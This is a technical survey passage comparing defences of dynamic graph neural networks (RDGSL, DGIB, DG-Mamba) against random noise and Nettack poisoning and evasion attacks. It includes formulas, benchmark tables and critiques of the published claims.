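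The effect may reinforce itself. If T-SHIELD drops most first contacts from training, the model trains on fewer examples of them and favours repeated behaviour even more, so it gives the next first contact a lower score. In payment data, a first transfer to an unknown account can signal fraud, but people also make one when they change landlord or hire a plumber. An MRR averaged over the whole stream can hide these errors, because regular users contribute most of the interactions. Separate scores for first and repeated contacts would reveal the errors, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Pal and colleagues report such scores.

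## Denoising successive snapshots inside the model: DG-Mamba and its predecessors

T-SHIELD drops interactions from a stream. When the graph is stored as a sequence of snapshots, a model can instead learn a weight for every edge in every snapshot while it learns to predict links, much as Pro-GNN does on a static graph. *DG-Mamba* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with computation that grows in proportion to the size of the graph and the number of snapshots. It withstood most of the attacks in its tests better than the other models did. But all the attacks were transferred, and an earlier model by the same team did better in five of the nine evasion tests.

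### Random noise is a weaker test than an attack

Several studies of changing graphs test robustness by adding random errors, which are much less likely than an attack to change a given node's class. In the averaging example, six chosen false neighbours were enough to change the class of a node with four true ones. If the six edges were random instead, in a graph where half the nodes have a score of +1 and half have −1, the average would become negative only if all six new neighbours had −1. The chance of that is $(1/2)^6$, or about 1.6%. Random errors also spread over the whole graph, so few nodes receive six of them.

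Resistance to noise still helps because real records contain accidental clicks and outdated links. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* also points out that a real attacker may be unable to rewrite arbitrary edges. But good performance under noise is little evidence that a model is safe from an attacker who chooses which edges to change.

### Two earlier methods for streams

In some temporal models, a new link changes the representations of the two nodes it joins and all their neighbours, so a single false link can affect a whole neighbourhood. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Knowledge Adaptation for Dynamic Graph Neural Networks*, limited this spread with Ada-DyGNN. When a link arrives, the model combines information from both neighbourhoods, giving less weight to older links. A second network then chooses whether to update each nearby node's representation. Ordinary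 gradient training can't handle such yes-or-no choices directly, so this network is trained with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward. The reward favours similar neighbours, so the method relies on homophily. Ada-DyGNN had the best results on three benchmark graphs and stayed robust when different amounts of noise were added to a dataset, though this doesn't show that it resists attacks.

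Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RDGSL*, weighted the edges themselves. For a new edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, their model, also called RDGSL, computes a noise score from the nodes' representations $z$:

$$S_{ij}(t) = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \beta_{ij}\sum_{p}\alpha_{pi}\,e^{-\delta(t-t_p)}\lVert z_p - z_j\rVert^2 + (1-\beta_{ij})\sum_{q}\alpha_{qj}\,e^{-\delta(t-t_q)}\lVert z_q - z_i\rVert^2$$

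Here $p$ runs over the past neighbours of $i$ and $q$ over those of $j$. The model learns $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$, and the exponentials reduce the influence of old interactions. The score is high if $j$ differs both from $i$ and from the nodes that $i$ has recently interacted with.

A small network predicts each edge's weight from the representations of its two nodes. Training pulls the weights of observed edges towards 1 and those of random pairs towards 0, and the noise score sets the strength of each pull. For an observed edge, the strength is $-\log\sigma(S/\epsilon)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\epsilon = 1$, this is 0.69 for a noise score of 0 and 0.02 for a score of 4. The model therefore learns high weights mainly from observed edges between similar nodes, and low weights mainly from random pairs of dissimilar nodes.

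Rescoring all earlier edges whenever a new one arrives would take about 12 billion evaluations on the Wikipedia stream. RDGSL avoids this by storing old weights and scoring only the new edges in each batch. The drawback is that an old edge apparently keeps its weight even if later events suggest it is false.

Zhang and colleagues tested RDGSL by deleting random edges and adding random false ones. The task was to predict changes in a node's label, such as a Wikipedia editor being banned. They also ran Pro-GNN on snapshots of the graph taken at the end of successive time intervals, and used a recurrent network to carry the results from one snapshot to the next. The table gives the AUC (also called the AUROC) as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50.

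| Stream | Edges | Pro-GNN | TGN | RDGSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | original | 82.4 | 87.8 | 89.9 |
| Wikipedia | disturbed | 67.8 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Reddit | original | 62.3 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| Reddit | disturbed | 56.3 | 57.6 | 64.1 |
| MOOC | original | 61.0 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| MOOC | disturbed | 54.6 | 61.2 | 70.9 |

RDGSL lost between one and five points, while TGN lost eight or more. Pro-GNN's static denoising hardly helped. On the disturbed Wikipedia stream, Pro-GNN scored about the same as GraphSAGE (68.2), a static network with no defence. All the disturbances were random, so these results also measure robustness to noise.

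### DGIB: keeping only useful information

The team behind DG-Mamba had previously built DGIB, a model for snapshot sequences. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Graph Information Bottleneck*, based it on the information bottleneck, which looks for a representation $Z$ that minimises

$$-I(Y;Z) + \beta\, I(\mathcal{D};Z)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A good $Z$ reveals much about the links to be predicted, $Y$, and little else about the input graphs, $\mathcal{D}$. An edge that doesn't improve the prediction only adds to the second term.

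*A Unified Framework of Graph Information Bottleneck for Robustness and Membership Privacy* (2023) reports that applying this objective to the node representations alone made a GCN more accurate after Metattack and Nettack but did not remove the effect of the false edges. DGIB therefore limits the information in the edge weights too. A node's neighbours include those from the previous snapshot, so the weights also control what passes between snapshots.

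In DGIB-Cat, the weights of a node's neighbours sum to 1, and the penalty on them measures how far they are from equal. For a node with five neighbours, ignoring one and weighting the other four equally gives a penalty of $\log_2(5/4)$, or 0.32 bits. Relying on a single neighbour gives $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits. The model can therefore drop one false edge with little penalty, but ignoring most of a neighbourhood has to bring a much larger benefit to be worthwhile. A second version, DGIB-Bern, keeps or drops each neighbour independently.

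When Yuan and colleagues applied a static version to each snapshot separately, it predicted the training snapshots much better than later ones. DGIB therefore has a second bottleneck, between the representations of past snapshots and the final one, which favours patterns the snapshots share.

They tested DGIB, and later DG-Mamba, on three graphs:

| Graph | What it records | Nodes | Links | Snapshots | Training / validation / test |
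|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | authors who publish together | 23,035 | 151,790 | 16 years | 10 / 1 / 5 |
| Yelp | customers' reviews of businesses | 13,095 | 65,375 | 24 months | 15 / 1 / 8 |
| ACT | students' actions in online courses | 20,408 | 202,339 | 30 days | 20 / 2 / 8 |

Unlike the seven static defences tested in 2022, DGIB shows a clear trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On COLLAB, increasing the compression lowered the AUC on clean data from 92.9 to 83.6, but with two Nettack changes it raised the AUC from 67.2 to 77.6 under evasion and from 57.2 to 64.0 under poisoning. The setting Yuan and colleagues chose scored 92.1 on clean data, 72.8 under evasion and 61.2 under poisoning.

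Removing the penalty on edge weights raised the AUC on COLLAB by 1.1 points on clean data, but lowered it by 4.6 points under evasion attacks and 4.0 under poisoning.

### DG-Mamba's shortcut for comparing nodes

DG-Mamba starts from attention, in which the weight between two nodes depends on how similar their representations are. If $q_u$ is a learned transformation of node $u$'s representation, the new representation is

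$$z_u' = \sum_v \frac{\exp(q_u^{\top} q_v)}{\sum_m \exp(q_u^{\top} q_m)}\; q_v$$

Comparing every pair of nodes in COLLAB this way would take about 530 million comparisons per snapshot. DG-Mamba instead uses a random function $\phi$ that turns each vector into a list of $m$ numbers, such that $\phi(q_u)^{\top}\phi(q_v)$ approximates $\exp(q_u^{\top}q_v)$. The formula then becomes

$$z_u' \approx \frac{\phi(q_u)^{\top}\left[\sum_v \phi(q_v)\, q_v^{\top}\right]}{\phi(q_u)^{\top}\left[\sum_m \phi(q_m)\right]}$$

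Neither sum in square brackets contains $u$, so the model can compute both once and reuse them for every node, provided all nodes sum over the same set. The paper writes the sum over each node's own neighbours, but the running time in its main text depends only on the number of nodes. This suggests that in practice each node receives information from all nodes in the current and previous snapshots. If so, the recorded edges matter mainly through the training objective, described below.

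Yuan and colleagues prove that the approximation error is below $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{\exp(6r/\tau)}{m\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $r$ limits the size of the vectors and a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more concentrated. They argue that this probability approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ approach 0. In fact the fraction then grows without limit, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even with $r = \tau = 1$, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% probability would take about 800,000 random features. In practice the approximation seems to do little harm, since replacing it with ordinary attention raised the AUC on clean COLLAB only from 93.6 to 94.0.

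### Carrying information between snapshots

Attention across time would compare every snapshot with every other, which takes 900 comparisons for 30 snapshots. DG-Mamba uses a state-space model, which keeps a running state $H$ and updates it once per snapshot:

$$H_t = \bar{A}\,H_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,H_t$$

The input $x_t$ is a single number per node, the average of its representation in snapshot $t$. In the simplest case, with one state and a decay rate of 1, the update is

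$$H_t = e^{-\Delta}H_{t-1} + \left(1 - e^{-\Delta}\right)x_t$$

The state keeps 90% of its old value when $\Delta$ is 0.1 and 14% when $\Delta$ is 2. DG-Mamba computes $\Delta$ from the current snapshot and from learned links between nodes in successive snapshots, so the balance between old and new information can change over time. This selective updating comes from Mamba, an earlier state-space model for sequences. DG-Mamba then adds a small multiple of the output $y_t$ to each node's representation.

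A false edge can still affect later snapshots, as it can in TGN's memory. If $\Delta$ stays at 0.1, 37% of a snapshot's contribution remains after ten more snapshots.

### Removing redundant structure

The training objective adds a penalty on the learned graph $\hat{G}$ to the usual loss for link prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{link}} + \mu\left[H(\hat{G}) + \beta\, D(\hat{G}\,\|\,G)\right]$$

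Here $H$ is the entropy of the edge weights (not the running state above). It is low when a few edges have most of the weight. The divergence $D$ is high when the learned graph gives little weight to edges in the observed graph $G$. For edges within a snapshot, DG-Mamba computes $D$ from the average of $-\log\hat{\alpha}_{uv}$ over each node's observed edges, where $\hat{\alpha}_{uv}$ is the learned weight of the edge between $u$ and $v$.

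Suppose a node has four neighbours, each with a weight of 0.25. Reducing one weight to 0.01 and raising the others to 0.33 lowers the entropy by 0.24 and raises the divergence by 0.60. This change lowers the total penalty when $\beta$ = 0.25 but raises it when $\beta$ = 0.5. The best values of $\beta$ in the tests on Yelp and ACT were also between 0.25 and 0.5.

The penalty doesn't distinguish false neighbours from genuine ones, because reducing any of the four weights changes it by the same amount. The model has to separate them using the link-prediction loss and the node features. After a poisoning attack, the divergence also pulls the learned graph towards the attacker's version. Removing the whole penalty lowered AUC by 2% to 4% on ACT, and removing the state-space model lowered AUC by about 1% to 3% on COLLAB and ACT.

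### Time and memory

For $T$ snapshots with an average of $|V|$ nodes and $|E|$ edges, the total work is

$$O\left(T(|V| + |E|)\right)$$

This estimate leaves out some of the setup. Before training, the model chooses links between successive snapshots by cosine similarity, and finding the most similar pairs exactly requires comparing every pair once.

Yuan and colleagues compared DG-Mamba with RDGSL across different numbers of nodes, and with DGIB-Cat across different numbers of snapshots. The table gives the largest savings in training time per round and peak memory.

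| Graph | Time saved over RDGSL | Memory saved over RDGSL | Time saved over DGIB-Cat | Memory saved over DGIB-Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 65.1% | 24.8% | 39.7% | 12.8% |
| Yelp | 71.3% | 45.8% | 38.4% | 28.9% |
| ACT | 62.0% | 32.7% | 61.3% | 15.7% |

RDGSL and DGIB ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics card when the graphs grew beyond 6.5 times their original scale, while DG-Mamba still ran at eight times, the largest scale tested.

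These savings are much smaller than expected from the formulas. DGIB's published estimate multiplies the number of nodes by the number of edges, which would make it thousands of times slower than DG-Mamba on ACT. DG-Mamba was at most 2.6 times as fast as DGIB, so DGIB's estimate is probably far too high. The tests on graphs of different sizes used the original graphs with nodes removed, so they don't show how DG-Mamba would run on a graph as large as OGB-arXiv.

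### Tests with random changes

For one of DG-Mamba's random tests, Yuan and colleagues sorted the links into five types, such as co-authorship in a particular research field, and removed one type from the training and validation graphs. They call this a structure attack, but it adds no false edges. It measures how well a model predicts an unfamiliar kind of link. DG-Mamba's AUC fell only from 93.6 to 92.6 on COLLAB and from 96.7 to 96.1 on ACT, while DGIB-Cat's fell from 92.7 to 84.2 and from 94.9 to 88.3.

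Random noise in the node features did far more damage. At the lowest of three noise levels, DG-Mamba's AUC on COLLAB fell to 68.5, about the same as after three evasion changes by Nettack. It still beat the other methods there, but on Yelp, DGIB-Bern did better than DG-Mamba at the two lower noise levels.

RDGSL did badly in these tests, scoring 82.3 on clean COLLAB compared with 88.3 for an undefended graph attention network (GAT). Zhang and colleagues designed it for streams and for predicting node labels, which may explain the difference.

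### Tests with Nettack

The targeted tests used Nettack with up to three changes per target. The table gives the AUC after evasion and poisoning attacks. The DGIB-Bern results come from the DGIB paper because the DG-Mamba paper leaves them out of this comparison. The two papers give identical figures for GAT and DGIB-Cat, which suggests that the DG-Mamba paper reused the earlier results and that the DGIB-Bern results can be compared with the others.

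| Graph | Model | Clean | Evasion, 1 | Evasion, 2 | Evasion, 3 | Poisoning, 1 | Poisoning, 2 | Poisoning, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | GAT | 88.3 | 76.2 | 66.6 | 57.9 | 66.6 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| COLLAB | DGIB-Cat | 92.7 | 81.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 72.6 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| COLLAB | DGIB-Bern | 92.2 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 56.6 |
| COLLAB | DG-Mamba | 93.6 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 68.8 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
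| Yelp | GAT | 77.9 | 68.0 | 59.5 | 50.3 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 50.2 |
| Yelp | DGIB-Cat | 79.5 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.7 | 67.4 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Yelp | DGIB-Bern | 76.9 | 72.3 | 61.0 | 54.3 | 68.6 | 56.7 | 53.2 |
| Yelp | DG-Mamba | 81.5 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 49.9 | 73.1 | 64.7 | 54.7 |
| ACT | GAT | 85.1 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 71.3 | 61.4 | 57.4 |
| ACT | DGIB-Cat | 94.9 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 67.7 | 80.2 | 68.7 | 64.4 |
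| ACT | DGIB-Bern | 94.5 | 89.8 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 70.8 | 65.3 |
| ACT | DG-Mamba | 96.7 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 67.1 | 85.5 | 75.6 | 65.7 |

DG-Mamba had the best result in all nine poisoning tests, by up to eight points. In the evasion tests, DGIB-Bern beat it on ACT at every budget and on Yelp with one or three changes. The gap was largest on ACT with three changes, where DGIB-Bern scored 80.0 and DG-Mamba 67.1.

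In the evasion results, DG-Mamba lost only about one point on each graph from a second change, but between 12 and 20 from a third. On Yelp, the third change lowered its score to the level of random guessing, slightly below even the undefended GAT's. These results don't fit Yuan and colleagues' description of DG-Mamba's decline under stronger attacks as more gradual than that of other models.

None of these attacks was adaptive. Yuan and colleagues computed the changes on a GAT, so the attacks were not tailored to DG-Mamba's edge weights or the way it links snapshots. Nettack was also designed for static graphs. Jeon and colleagues warn that attacks on separate snapshots ignore the order of events and can therefore be ineffective. They describe two attacks for snapshot sequences, TGA and TD-PGD, which require full access to the target model. TD-PGD adds up gradients across snapshots, so it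 would be a natural test for DG-Mamba, which trains by gradients throughout. Neither paper by Yuan and colleagues includes such a test.

Zhao and colleagues also studied attacks on snapshot sequences and defences against them in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Discrete Time Dynamic Graphs* (2024). Jeon and colleagues cite it as an example of work that treats a temporal graph as static snapshots or neglects how structure and time interact.

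### The cost of retraining

In principle, a trained DG-Mamba can process a new snapshot by updating its stored state, with work that depends only on that snapshot and the previous one. It doesn't need to rerun an outside filter for each snapshot.

Training is more expensive, because every round passes over the whole training history. Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 rounds and stopped after 50 without improvement. If the data drift and the defender retrains on the full history after each new snapshot, the number of snapshots processed in each round of training adds up to

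$$1 + 2 + \dots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

For a year of daily snapshots, this is 66,795, compared with 365 for training once at the end. The work for a single training run grows in proportion to the length of the history, but the total for repeated retraining grows with the square of that length. Training only on recent snapshots would take less computation, but the model would lose some of the long-range patterns that the state-space model is meant to capture.

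The published tests don't show how often a model needs retraining, because Yuan and colleagues trained each model once and reported a single score for the whole test period, five years on COLLAB and eight days on ACT. The defender also has to retrain after discovering false edges in an old snapshot, as with TGN.

Snapshots also delay new edges, because an edge reaches the model only when its snapshot is complete. The average wait is six months for COLLAB's yearly snapshots and 12 hours for ACT's daily ones. Shorter snapshots would reduce the delay, but the model would have to train on more of them, and each would contain fewer edges.
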